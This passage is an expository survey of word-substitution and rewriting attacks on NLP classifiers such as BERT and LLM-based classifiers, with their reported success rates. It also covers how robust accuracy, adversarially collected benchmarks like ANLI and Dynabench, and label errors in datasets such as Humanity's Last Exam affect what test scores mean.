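The attack success rate is 87% on MR, 85% on IMDB and 96% on SNLI. The attack changes only about three words in a short review, 13 in a long one and one or two in an SNLI hypothesis. Older models did even worse. The accuracy of a word-based convolutional network on IMDB fell from 89.2% to 0.0% with 3.5% of the words changed.

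Replacing random words with good substitutes does some damage, but most of the attack's effect comes from replacing the words the model relies on. When Jin and colleagues chose the words at random but kept everything else the same, including the share of words changed, BERT's accuracy was 68.3% instead of 11.5% on MR and 59.2% instead of 4.0% on SNLI.

The sentence filter makes less difference to the score. Without it, accuracy on MR would have been 6.2%, and the attack would have needed 131 queries instead of 166. But the filter removes some very poor substitutes. In a review that called animated faces "expressive", the attack replaced that word with "affective" with the filter and "diction" without it.

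### Substitutes that fit the sentence

TextFooler looks up synonyms for a word without regard to the sentence around it. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) gives an example in which TextFooler turned "This film offers many delights and surprises" into "This flick citations disparate revel and surprises". Several attacks from 2020 instead take candidate replacements from a copy of BERT that, unlike the one under attack, has not been trained for the specific task.

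BAE masks the important word and uses BERT to predict replacements. It can also use BERT to insert a new word beside the important one. A predicted word can fit the sentence but reverse its meaning. In "the food was good", for example, BERT may well replace "good" with "bad". BAE relies on the sentence filter, with a minimum similarity of 0.8, to catch such cases. Replacing words lowered BERT's accuracy on MR from 85.3% to 44.1%, and combining replacement with insertion lowered it to 19.2%.

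In *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020), BERT suggests replacements for a word while the original stays visible. If the attack hid "cat" in "I like the cat", BERT could just as easily suggest "dog" as a word with a similar meaning to "cat". Leaving the word in place also lets BERT suggest candidates for every position in a single run. For sentiment tasks, the attack removes known antonyms from the candidates, because BERT does not distinguish them from synonyms.

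On IMDB, BERT-Attack lowered BERT's accuracy from 90.9% to 11.4% by changing 4.4% of the words, using 454 queries. It was slightly more effective than TextFooler and used fewer than half as many queries. On SNLI hypotheses, which average eight words, TextFooler lowered BERT's accuracy to 4.0%, compared with 7.4% for BERT-Attack, though BERT-Attack changed fewer words. Li and colleagues suggest that very short sentences give BERT too little context to find good replacements.

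A third variant gives BERT both the intact sentence and a copy with the word hidden. Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *A Context Aware Approach for Generating Natural Language Attacks*, tested it on the same texts as TextFooler. In this test, using context mainly improved grammar. BERT's accuracy on SNLI was almost the same under both attacks (3.6% and 4.0%), but grammatical errors increased by 1.9% with this variant, compared with 9.7% with TextFooler.

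### Evolving many versions at once

The attacks described so far mostly build up one altered text and never undo a swap, so an early swap can rule out a better combination. The genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues instead keeps a population of 60 versions, each of which starts with one random word replaced. Versions that come closer to fooling the model are more likely to become parents, and a child takes each word at random from one of its two parents. The algorithm then replaces one more word in the child and repeats the process for up to 20 generations.

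This attack succeeded on 97% of IMDB reviews against an LSTM, compared with 52% when the same replacement step worked on a single text. Against a small NLI model, it succeeded on 70% of SNLI items. Jin and colleagues compared this 70% with TextFooler's 95.8%, but the two attacks had different target models and different goals. Alzantot and colleagues required an entailment to become a contradiction or the reverse, whereas any wrong label, including "neutral", counted as a success for TextFooler.

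*Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) uses a population in another way, modelled on the movement of a flock of birds. The algorithm records the best form each version of the text has had so far and the best form any version has reached. In every round, it may copy words from these two forms into each version, drawing more on the version's own best form at first and on the group's later. It also replaces words at random to keep the search varied, but does this less often as a version moves away from the original.

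The candidate replacements come from HowNet, a dictionary that describes word meanings with about 2,000 basic units called sememes. Two words can replace each other if a sense of one has the same sememes as a sense of the other. This gives about 11 candidates per word on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, compared with about three from the thesaurus WordNet. WordNet has no replacements for "pie", while HowNet has dozens, mostly other foods. Replacing "pie" with "cake" doesn't change the sentiment of a sentence, but it could change the right answer in NLI.

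The full attack fooled BERT on 98.7% of IMDB reviews, 91.2% of SST-2 sentences and 78.9% of SNLI items. Zang and colleagues also varied the search method and the source of substitute words separately, which few other papers do. With WordNet synonyms on SST-2, a greedy search (one that always takes the best next step) fooled BERT 64.6% of the time, and the flock-like search 80.9%. Adding the HowNet candidates raised this to 91.2%, so both a better search and a larger choice of words helped.

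Loosening the constraints can have a similar effect. When Zang and colleagues relaxed the limits on which substitutes the genetic attack could use, its success rate against BERT on SST-2 rose from about 66% to 83.5%, but the original label no longer fit as many of the altered texts.

*Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, June 2026) describes GAversary, an evolutionary attack with hardly any constraints. GAversary can choose any word except a stop word. It uses up to four words on either side to estimate what kind of word belongs in the gap, then picks the candidate that changes the classifier's prediction the most. It does not check part of speech or overall similarity.

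They compared it with BAE and with A2T, which uses gradients to rank the words. A word-based convolutional network that classified 76.8% of the MR reviews correctly fell to 5.8% under GAversary and 27.6% under BAE. The results for BERT on MR can be set beside those from earlier papers:

| Attack | Source of the figures | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
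| TextFooler | Jin and colleagues | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| TextFooler | Garg and Ramakrishnan | 85.3% | 30.7% | not given | not given |
| BAE, replacing only | Garg and Ramakrishnan | 85.3% | 44.1% | not given | not given |
| BAE | Singh and colleagues | 84.2% | 36.5% | 13.7% | 63 |
| A2T | Singh and colleagues | 84.2% | 59.8% | 12.0% | 18 |
| GAversary | Singh and colleagues | 84.2% | 19.5% | 20.7% | 133 |

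GAversary is the most damaging of the three attacks Singh and colleagues ran, but it also changes the most words. It doesn't obviously improve on TextFooler, which lowered BERT's accuracy further in 2019 while changing fewer words. On AG News, GAversary lowered BERT's accuracy only from 95.1% to 73.2%.

The two rows for TextFooler show how much these figures depend on the attack's settings. The same attack on the same kind of model reduced accuracy to 11.5% in one paper and 30.7% in another, by Garg and Ramakrishnan. The altered texts had an average similarity to the originals of 0.65 in the first paper and 0.90 in the second. Garg and Ramakrishnan probably used a stricter similarity filter, which would have made TextFooler look weaker compared with their own attack. Each team also trained its own copy of BERT, so small differences between rows mean little.

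### Rewriting the whole text

Swapping words leaves the structure of a sentence intact. A large language model can rewrite the whole sentence, which gives the search far more variants to try but makes the result harder to compare with the original. Because several words and their order change at once, it is unclear which change fooled the classifier.

*Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) compares three language models as attackers. Each paraphrased statements to change the verdict of a classifier that labels them truthful or deceptive. The measure is the largest change in the classifier's confidence in the original label, in percentage points, averaged over the statements:

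| Attacker | All statements | Deceptive statements | Truthful statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | −38.6 | −60.0 | −9.6 |
| Gemma 4 | −30.7 | −45.9 | −9.7 |
| Qwen 3 | −27.3 | −34.6 | −17.1 |

Llama 3.3 was the most effective attacker overall, although Gemma 4 is newer. But success depended more on the kind of statement than on the attacker. All three attackers were much better at making deceptive statements look truthful than the reverse, a difference that an average over both labels would hide. Paraphrasing itself may push this classifier towards "truthful", whichever label the attack targets.

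Jin and colleagues found a similar imbalance when they used TextFooler on fake news detection. They could easily make the model classify a real article as fake, but the reverse was much harder.

### Large language models as classifiers

When the classifier is a large language model, the attacker may see only the label and no probabilities. TextFooler then can't carry out its first step, which is to rank words by importance. Deleting one word from a review rarely changes the label, so nearly every word would seem unimportant.

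Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PivotAttack*, get around this by asking the opposite question: which words are enough to hold the prediction in place? For a set of words S, the attack keeps those words, alters others at random and counts how often the label survives:

p(S) = share of the altered texts that keep the original label

The attack starts with an empty set of words, S, and adds one word at a time until p(S), which measures how reliably those words keep the prediction unchanged, passes a threshold. In a review that praised "one great character interaction", the word "great" kept the prediction unchanged more reliably than any other single word but did not pass the threshold until "character" was added. To save queries, the attack runs more trials on sets whose p(S) is close to the threshold and few on clear cases. It then replaces the chosen words with near-synonyms.

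Each attack could make only 100 queries per text. The targets included Gemma 3 with only a prompt, and Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, both with only a prompt and after further training on the task. Liang and colleagues report that the prompted models were highly vulnerable and that further training made Qwen more robust, though PivotAttack still beat the other attacks they tried on it. *SEP-Attack* (2026) targets Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 with texts prepared on other models.

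*From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) tested rewriting attacks on larger models, using GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B as classifiers for tasks such as detecting spam and false political claims. An older method, in which language models make standard edits such as typing errors, synonyms and unguided paraphrases, almost never changed the prediction. The paper's own attack rewrites the text, checks the classifier's new answer and tries again, for up to eight rounds. It succeeded on about half to nearly all of the texts, depending on the task, and was generally less successful against GPT-4o than against Llama.

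Fixed edits also failed against DistilBERT in the spam test by Hummel and colleagues, yet searches have fooled BERT, the model it was distilled from. The first result therefore does not show that large models are robust to small edits. Feedback changed the outcome for GPT-4o, because the attacker could see which attempts had failed and respond to them. The rewriting attack could also change more of the text than a synonym swap, and another language model judged whether the meaning had survived. With Llama as the judge, some rewritten messages passed although they contained only fragments of the original.

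These experiments don't show whether GPT-4o would withstand a word-swapping search like TextFooler's, because the only word swaps in the comparison were made without a search. The language models attacked here all date from 2025 or earlier, so their failure rates are weak evidence of how often the strongest models of late 2026 would fail.

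## What a score on each kind of test measures, in theory

TextFooler lowered BERT's accuracy on short film reviews to 11.5%, and the BERT model that ANLI's first-round writers tried to fool scored zero on the examples that fooled it. Both figures are percentages of correct answers, but they are calculated on different kinds of examples.

### Three kinds of accuracy

Let f be a classifier, x a text and y its correct label. Standard accuracy is the probability that f is right about an item from some ordinary source D, such as the reviews on a website:

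standard accuracy of f = P[ f(x) = y ], with (x, y) from D

Robust accuracy uses the same items but sets a stricter condition. Let B(x) contain every version of x that the rules of an attack allow, including x itself. An item counts only if f is right about all of them:

robust accuracy of f = P[ f(x′) = y for every x′ in B(x) ], with (x, y) from D

Robust accuracy can therefore never exceed standard accuracy. It also depends on the substitution rules, since a longer list of permitted synonyms makes B(x) larger and the condition harder to meet. The definition assumes that every text in B(x) still has the label y, but real substitutions sometimes change the correct label.

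The remaining quantity is accuracy on items that people wrote and f got wrong. Let W be the valid examples that people produce when they try to fool a model. The researchers keep those that fooled f and give them to a model g:

accuracy of g on the set collected against f = P[ g(x) = y, given that f(x) ≠ y ], with (x, y) from W

If a test contains only items that a model f got wrong, f scores zero on it. The score is zero whether the writers fooled f on every attempt or once in a thousand, so it contains no information about f.

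A milder version of this penalty applies when several models help to select the items. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) studies benchmarks that keep a question only if few models in a panel answer it correctly. Suppose the panel has four models and the benchmark keeps a question if fewer than two are right. Model A affects the selection only when exactly one of the other three is right. The benchmark then keeps the question if A is wrong and drops it if A is right, so A's effect on the selection can never raise its own score.

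Suppose the panel keeps 100 questions and A answers 26 of them correctly. Replacing A on the panel with an outside model might remove six questions that A got wrong and add four that A got right. A would then answer 30 of 98 correctly, or 30.6% instead of 26%.

Li measured the effect with random panels on stored results from BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark. Voting lowered a model's score by 4.07 percentage points in a panel of eight and by 0.39 points in a panel of 96. About a third of the penalty remained when Li scored the models on the same tasks in a different prompt format that was not used in the vote. The selected tasks therefore reflected some lasting weaknesses as well as chance errors.

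### What a failed attack leaves open

An attack tests only some of the texts in B(x). If one of them fools f, then f is not robust on that item, but if none does, the attack may have missed one that would. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy. For example, BERT's robust accuracy on those film reviews, under TextFooler's rules, was at most 11.5%.

Testing every version would give the exact figure, but there are far too many. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, allowed each word to be swapped for one of a few similar words and found that the median IMDB review had 10³¹ possible versions. At a million versions a second, testing that review would take about 3 × 10¹⁷ years.

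A better search lowers the upper bound on a classifier's robustness. With the same synonyms, Zang and colleagues' particle swarm search fooled BERT more often than a greedy search did, so testing with only the greedy search would have overestimated BERT's robustness.

Certification proves that no allowed version of a text can change the prediction. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) does this for edits that insert, delete or replace one character. The method calculates an upper bound, G, on how much a single edit can change the right label's lead over any other label. If the lead is m, the prediction is safe against m/G edits, rounded down. For example, with a lead of 2.5 and a G of 1, no two edits can change the prediction.

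On AG News, this method certified 38.80% of articles against any one edit and 13.93% against any two. These figures are lower bounds, because G is a cautious estimate and most edits do less damage. Together, the two approaches give:

certified share ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

The bounds can be far apart. Jia and colleagues' method calculates, for every number inside the network, a range that covers all the permitted substitutions, then checks whether the correct label still scores highest in the worst case. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) found that such ranges were very loose for ordinarily trained models of newer designs like Mamba.

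For human-written examples, there is nothing to certify. Nobody has defined the set of sentences that a writer might have tried.

### How the target affects the ranking

Suppose that f gets 10% of what writers produce wrong, g gets 5% wrong, and 4% fools both. The score of g on the set collected against f is then:

1 − (share that fools both) / (share that fools f) = 1 − 4/10 = 60%

Doing the same for the other combinations gives:

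| | Set collected against f | Set collected against g |
|---|---|---|
| Score of f | 0% | 20% |
| Score of g | 60% | 0% |

Model g is better than f, making half as many errors, but it scores higher only on the set collected against f. On the other set, f scores 20 points higher.

The scores also depend on how much the two models' errors overlap. With the same 5% error rate, g would score 50% on f's set if every example that fooled g also fooled f, and 100% if no example fooled both.

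The calculation assumes that writers produce the same examples whichever model they face. Real writers adapt to their target, which can favour the other models further. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) found that measured rankings change with the target.

A model can even score higher because its errors are unusual. Suppose a third model, h, gets 20% of the writers' examples wrong, but only 2% of the examples are ones that both h and f get wrong, and only 1% are ones that both h and g get wrong. Then h scores 80% on both sets, well ahead of g, although it makes four times as many errors as g across all the examples.

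### Bowman and Dahl's objection

This possibility is central to Bowman and Dahl's criticism in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021). A new model can top the leaderboard by making fewer errors than the target or just different ones, because the test doesn't include the examples that would reveal its new errors. Researchers could exploit this by pretraining a model on different text from the target's, so that the two share fewer mistakes.

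More generally, Bowman and Dahl argue that adversarial collection ensures low scores but obscures the abilities that a benchmark should measure. They propose four criteria for a good benchmark:

1. A good score should mean that the model performs the task reliably on the kind of text in question.
2. The labels should be correct and unambiguous.
3. The test should have enough statistical power to detect any difference between models that matters.
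4. The test should reveal harmful social biases and should not reward models for having them.

The main problem with adversarial collection, under the first criterion, is that it can leave out skills the target model already has. If the target handles negation well, for example, few sentences with negation will fool it, so few will enter the test. The test then cannot show that a later model handles negation badly. Bowman and Dahl want a benchmark to cover everything the task requires, including what current models can already do.

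Writing an example to fool a model doesn't settle which label is correct. Bowman and Dahl ask whether "Ed ate a burrito" entails "Ed ate a sandwich". Most speakers of US English would probably say no, but some people have seriously argued that it does.

Adversarial collection helps more with statistical power. A few thousand items are usually enough to detect an improvement from 80% to 81%, but detecting one from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many. Hard examples keep scores from getting that close to 100%. However, detecting a small difference is of little use if it would disappear with another target model. Bowman and Dahl would rather make tests harder through better data collection, with more expert involvement and more careful checking, and measure bias with separate tests.

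### The case for testing against live models

Kiela and colleagues answered many of the same objections in their 2021 paper on Dynabench. They mainly argue that the worst case is more interesting than the average case, because systems in critical roles have to cope with the worst case too. They accept that adversarial examples may be unnatural, and recommend combining them with other data, preferably from natural sources. They also suggest using target models of different designs, as in ANLI's fourth round, and testing new models on every round as well as on good static test sets.

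In the example above, averaging over both test sets puts g (30%) and f (10%) in the right order, but h still scores 80% because nobody wrote examples against it. Kiela and colleagues call the problem of future models a "very valid criticism". They assume that a varied group of good models is a reasonable substitute for models that don't exist yet, but acknowledge that this isn't guaranteed.

Human-written adversarial examples don't measure a model's worst case, because the writers aren't limited to a defined set of texts. Without such a limit, the worst case is a test made up entirely of the model's errors. Bowman and Dahl point out that any model that makes some errors would score zero on such a test. Robust accuracy avoids this problem because it considers only the versions of each text in B(x). Human-written examples show what particular people found with the time, attempts and feedback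 they had.

Both papers support a more useful measure, how often writers succeed. Bowman and Dahl suggest occasional competitions to compare how hard it is to find valid errors in each system. Kiela and colleagues report verified error rates like those for ANLI, ranging from 33% to 44% on Dynabench's first four tasks. In the invented example, the error rates are 10% for f and 5% for g. These rates rank the models correctly however much the models' errors overlap, provided the writers and passages are comparable.

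### What repeated rounds can achieve

Kiela and colleagues expected that writers would eventually expose any bias in the models if the rounds continued. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, asked how much progress such a process can guarantee. Their basic model makes these assumptions:

- On any dataset, researchers can train a classifier with an error rate of at most ε.
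- Writers find all of the classifier's errors on the texts of interest, in the proportions in which they occur.
- Every label is correct, and some classifier of the available kind gets every item right.
- Each new dataset mixes the original data with the errors from all earlier rounds.

The final prediction is a majority vote of all the classifiers trained so far. If ε is zero, three classifiers are enough to make the vote always correct, because each one gets its predecessors' errors right and so no two make the same mistake.

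For a larger ε, suppose that the original data are representative and that each mix has equal parts. The second classifier trains on a mix that is half original data and half errors of the first classifier. Its error rate on the whole mix is at most ε, so on either half it is at most 2ε. The first classifier is wrong on at most ε of all texts, and the second on at most 2ε of those, so both are wrong on at most:

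ε × 2ε = 2ε²

By the same reasoning, the probability that both classifiers are wrong is at most 3ε² for the first and third and 6ε² for the second and third. The vote is wrong only if at least two classifiers are wrong, so its error rate is at most 11ε². If ε is 1%, this bound is 0.11%, a large improvement over a single classifier.

Further rounds may not lower the error rate. Shirali and colleagues prove that, for any number of rounds and any weighting of the data and votes, there are cases in which the error rate is at least ε²/8. This is because a later classifier can get wrong what earlier ones had learned to get right. For example, after 19 rounds of errors, the dataset has 20 equal parts, so a classifier with a 5% overall error rate could get one entire part wrong.

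This proves only that progress can stall. To see whether it does in practice, Shirali and colleagues simulated the process on SNLI and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They gave more weight to existing items that the latest classifier had got wrong, instead of asking people for new examples. They used only items that an initial classifier had got right, so perfect accuracy was possible in principle. The majority vote still fell short of perfect accuracy on average, over 50 runs on SNLI and 100 on CIFAR-10.

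Wrong labels make the problem worse because they can account for most of a classifier's apparent errors. If 10% of texts are given one of two labels at random, and a classifier also gets 1% of all texts wrong for other reasons, it will disagree with about half of the random labels, or 5% of all texts. Five-sixths of its apparent errors will then be noise. Shirali and colleagues prove that mislabeled texts can come to make up a substantial share of the data, though their theoretical model leaves out the human checkers, who would discard some of these texts.

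In a more complicated design, the organisers run the three-round procedure three times, adding the errors of each majority vote to the data for the next run, and then take a vote among the three results. This reduces the error further, to the order of ε³, but requires nine rounds of training. As of 2022, no real experiment had gone beyond twenty rounds.

The assumption that writers find every error is very generous, since real writers will miss some. It therefore strengthens the negative results, but it makes the positive results weak evidence of what a real project would achieve.

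### Why neither method gives a failure rate

A single valid adversarial example proves that a model fails on a text whose correct label is clear to people. But estimating how often the model fails in use requires a sample of the texts it will actually receive, which neither method provides.

Suppose that one in every million permitted versions of each review fools a classifier. A perfect attack would find such a version for every review, so robust accuracy would be zero, even though a permitted version picked at random would fool the classifier only one time in a million.

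Human writers also look for failures on purpose, so their success rate doesn't show how often an ordinary user would encounter one. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) warns that adding many adversarial examples can change the distribution of the data and overemphasise rare events. This matters less for a system such as a spam filter, which some people do try to defeat. Even there, the failure rate depends on how many attempts they make and how much they can learn from each one.

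Standard accuracy has a similar limitation when the test items differ from the texts a model handles in use. Few applications involve comparing two sentences about a photograph, as SNLI does, so an SNLI score is weak evidence of how often a model would fail in a real application. To find out how much a known weakness matters, researchers would have to collect texts from that application, count how many are of the kind the weakness affects, and measure how often the model gets those wrong.

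## Human checks on whether the examples are valid

Robust accuracy and scores on human-written test sets are both calculated as if every label were correct, so a model can lose a point for a correct answer when an example is invalid. An adversarial example is valid if new readers would give it the label it carries. An automated attack changes a text but keeps its original label, which may no longer be correct. A person writing a new example may give it the wrong label or write a text that has no single correct label.

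### How looking for errors concentrates bad labels

Suppose that writers produce 1,000 examples and mislabel 3% of them. The target model gets 10% of the 970 sound examples wrong and disagrees with the label on 90% of the 30 bad ones. (The second rate is high because a model that answers a mislabelled example correctly always disagrees with the label.) The apparent errors are then:

- 970 × 0.10 = 97 real model errors
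- 30 × 0.90 = 27 label errors

So 27 of the 124 apparent errors, or about 22%, are label errors, although the writers mislabelled only 3% of what they wrote. In general, if e is the share of mislabelled examples, r the model's error rate on sound examples and d its rate of disagreement with bad labels:

share of apparent errors that are label errors = e·d / [ e·d + (1 − e)·r ]

The share of label errors rises as the model improves. If r falls from 10% to 1% and nothing else changes, the writers find only about 10 real errors alongside the same 27 label errors, which brings the share to 74%.

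Having other people check the examples helps, but checks that are strict enough for one target model can be much too lax for its successor. Suppose the checkers reject 80% of the mislabelled examples and mistakenly reject 10% of the correctly labelled ones. Against the weaker model, about 87 real errors and 5 label errors remain, so 6% of the final test set is mislabelled. Against the stronger model, about 9 real errors and 5 label errors remain, so 38% is mislabelled.

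### The labels in ANLI

Across ANLI's three rounds, the target models disagreed with the writer on 18.54% of attempts, but the checkers confirmed a model error on only 9.52%. The rejected examples were therefore about 9% of all attempts, three times the share of bad labels in the invented case. Not all of these labels were plainly wrong, since the checkers disagreed with each other on some examples.

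The checks seem to have removed most of the bad examples. Nie and colleagues had a linguist review 500 development items from each round, and the linguist flagged 4% as ambiguous or debatable in round 1 and 3% in each later round. These figures rest on one person's judgment, and the linguist's main task was to sort the items by type of inference, so a dedicated audit might have found more problem items.

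The checkers' votes suggest that more of the items are open to dispute. The first two checkers chose the writer's label 86.1% of the time in round 1 and 83.9% in round 3. An item could enter ANLI's development or test set only if at least one of these two checkers agreed with the writer, which raises ANLI's rates relative to those for SNLI (85.8%) and MNLI (85.2%). Under that rule, ANLI's rates mean that one of the two checkers disagreed with the writer on about 28% of the items in round 1 and about 32% in round 3.

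Checkers can unanimously approve a debatable label. In one ANLI development item, Greg gives all the information he feels comfortable sharing, and the hypothesis is that he gave some of it. The writer and both checkers chose "contradiction", presumably because "some" usually suggests "not all" in conversation. The model's prediction of "entailment" counts as an error in ANLI, although it is logically correct, since anyone who gives all of something also gives some of it.

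Another label was correct when the writer chose it but no longer is. The passage describes *Toolbox Murders*, a 2004 horror film that is a remake of a 1978 film with the same title. The hypothesis was that *Toolbox Murders* is both 41 and 15 years old. The writer explained that this was true because the year was 2019, and both checkers agreed that it was an entailment.

Greg's case shows why disagreement with a label isn't always a sign of error. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, developed a way to separate mistakes from readings people hold for good reasons. Annotators relabelled 500 MNLI items and explained every label they gave. They then judged whether each explanation supported its label, making 7,732 judgements on 1,933 explanations. Under this procedure, both "entailment" and "contradiction" might well count as valid labels for Greg's example. ANLI's checkers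 voted on labels without giving reasons, so their votes don't show whether a dissenter was careless or had a good argument.

### When the software misjudges who won

In question answering, even when the person's answer is correct, the software can misjudge whether the model's answer matches it. For *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*, Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022) wrote 100 questions on Dynabench and compared the platform's scoring of the model's answers with their own. All three had postgraduate training in linguistics and language processing.

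| Platform's verdict | Annotators' verdict | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Model fooled | Model fooled | 45 |
| Model not fooled | Model not fooled | 43 |
| Model not fooled | Model fooled | 10 |
| Model fooled | Model not fooled | 2 |

The platform credited them with 47 successes, but they counted 55. The ten missed successes came mainly from the F1 rule, under which the model wins if its answer overlaps enough with the person's. One question asked what a film producer was working on. The correct answer was "A sequel to Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy", but the model gave only the title of the first film. All four of the model's words appear in the seven-word correct answer, so F1 is 0.73, well above the threshold of 0.4. In another case, the model said a walkway closed to pedestrians at 3:30 pm instead of 6:00 pm, but still won because most of its other words matched.

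Only 2 of the 47 recorded successes were false, both because annotators selected the wrong answer on the screen by mistake. A missed success makes the model look stronger during collection but adds no bad question to the test set, whereas a false success adds a question with the wrong answer unless a checker catches it. The sample is small, and the annotators were judging their own questions before anyone else had checked them.

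The scoring rule also influenced the questions they wrote. They noticed that the model tended to give short answers and began asking for things like the "full location" of a plot, for which its answers were often incomplete. Such questions can be valid, but Romero Diaz and colleagues thought that many of their successful questions were unnatural and probably of little use for real applications.

### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

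The screening for Humanity's Last Exam selected for bad labels in the same way. If 5% of the 70,000 logged attempts had a wrong official answer and the models matched none of those answers, 3,500 of the 13,000 questions sent to reviewers, or 27%, would have had wrong answers.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) rechecked all 2,500 public questions. The researchers work for the Chinese company Alibaba, some of them on its Qwen language models. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and its written solution separately, while several language models tried each question eight times. Internal experts then accepted 668 questions as they stood, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain.

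This doesn't mean that nearly three-quarters of the questions had wrong answers. Some repairs changed only the written solution, which doesn't affect a model's score. "Uncertain" often meant that the team lacked the evidence or expertise to decide. The team usually gave this label to the physics, engineering and humanities questions that it had not accepted at first.

The models' scores give a better idea of how much the faults mattered. On text-only questions where the team had changed the question or the answer, seven models scored between 8% and 20% before the changes and between 43% and 52% after them. On all the text-only questions, their scores rose by about 8 to 12 percentage points. If scores on the other questions stayed the same, then:

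gain on all questions = share of questions changed × gain on the changed questions

For GPT-5.2, the gains were 9.95 and 38.04 points, so the share is about 26%. For the other models, it is between 24% and 29%. So roughly a quarter of the text-only questions had a fault that could affect scores. This is more than the 15.4% that Phan and colleagues estimated, and close to the 29% that an outside audit found in chemistry and biology.

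One repaired question was about speculative decoding, in which a draft model proposes words and a target model accepts or rejects them. The task was to give the fraction of the draft's words that the target would accept if the two models were identical. The official answer was "less than 1", because different calculations on a graphics chip can give slightly different numbers. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which follows from the algorithm's formula. A model that gave this theoretical answer would have been marked wrong on the original question, and a question could pass the screening only if models got it wrong.

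Some of the gain in scores may come from the auditing method. Language models helped to find the faults and suggest repairs, so the corrected answers may favour what models tend to say, although experts made the final decisions. The corrections raised all seven models' scores but left their order unchanged, apart from breaking a tie.

### Synonym swaps that change the answer

An attack on a classifier also tends to select invalid examples, because it looks for swaps that change the model's prediction, and a swap that changes the correct label is likely to change a good model's prediction too. Suppose an attack tries 1,000 swaps, and 50 of them change the correct label. The model rightly changes its prediction for 45 of these, and wrongly changes it for 1% of the other 950, or about 10. More than 80% of the attack's apparent successes would then be correct answers by the model. The constraints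 are meant to remove the 50 invalid swaps before they are tried on the model.

An adversarial example can meet one of the four constraints that Morris and colleagues set out and fail another. Replacing "summer's" with "winter's" in Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" keeps the sentence grammatical but changes its meaning. Changing the opening to "Am I gonna compare thee" preserves the meaning but may make a reader suspicious.

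An edit that preserves a text's meaning usually preserves its label, but not always. If the task is to tell modern English from Shakespeare's, replacing "why" with "wherefore" changes the label but not the meaning.

They then tested whether TextFooler and the genetic attack met these standards. They asked people to rate their agreement that the changes had preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and required an average of 4. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70. In one review, TextFooler changed a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT changed its prediction from positive to negative, which is reasonable given the new wording.

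LanguageTool, an automatic grammar checker, found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples, 32% of the genetic attack's and 38% overall. Many were mistakes that people rarely make. For example, the checker found "a" or "an" before a plural word 20 times in the originals and 294 times in the altered texts. Judges who saw a mix of real and altered film reviews could tell which were which 69.2% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

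To find out how well the attack would do under stricter rules, Morris and colleagues kept TextFooler's search but raised its similarity thresholds to levels that matched people's judgements. They also rejected any swap that introduced a grammatical error. The table gives the attack success rate against BERT, and the average meaning rating where people judged it:

| Dataset | Success before | Success after | Meaning before | Meaning after |
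|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (long film reviews) | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| MR (short film reviews) | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | not rated | not rated |
| MNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% | not rated | not rated |

The attack success rate fell by 71 to 88 percentage points, mostly because of the stricter word similarity rule. On MR, the rate would have been 52.9% without that rule, 28.7% without the sentence similarity rule, and 11.6% without the grammar check.

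Some of the lost successes were probably valid, because a strict automatic filter also rejects good synonyms, and some texts that scored below 4 for meaning probably kept their labels. The low success rates measure how often this search could fool BERT with swaps that people would mostly accept. A better search or a more accurate filter might yield more successes.

Morris and colleagues also found that TextFooler's higher reported success rate came from looser constraints, not from a better search than the genetic attack's. Under identical constraints on MR, the genetic search succeeded slightly more often, at 95.0% against 91.1% with TextFooler's original rules and 12.0% against 10.6% with the strict ones. TextFooler's search uses far fewer queries, though, with 27 per text under the strict rules against more than 4,400 for the genetic search.

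### Whether readers still see the original label

Showing people only the altered text and asking them to label it tests validity more directly than meaning ratings do. Few attack papers did this with many readers. Jin and colleagues used two people in their human evaluation, and Garg and Ramakrishnan used three. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (*How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, 2023) recruited 378 adults and tested nine word-based attacks on film and business reviews of up to 50 words. All the altered reviews had fooled DistilBERT.

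Each participant first saw five altered reviews and five unaltered ones, and judged whether each was positive or negative and whether a computer had changed it. Later, they saw the original beside the altered version and rated how well the altered version kept the meaning, from 1 to 4.

| Attack | Method | Readers chose the original label | Readers suspected a computer | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
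|---|---|---|---|---|
| IGA | Genetic search | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.58 |
| Kuleshov | Greedy search | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | Greedy search | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| FGA | Faster version of the genetic attack | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | Greedy search | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | Words from a language model | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
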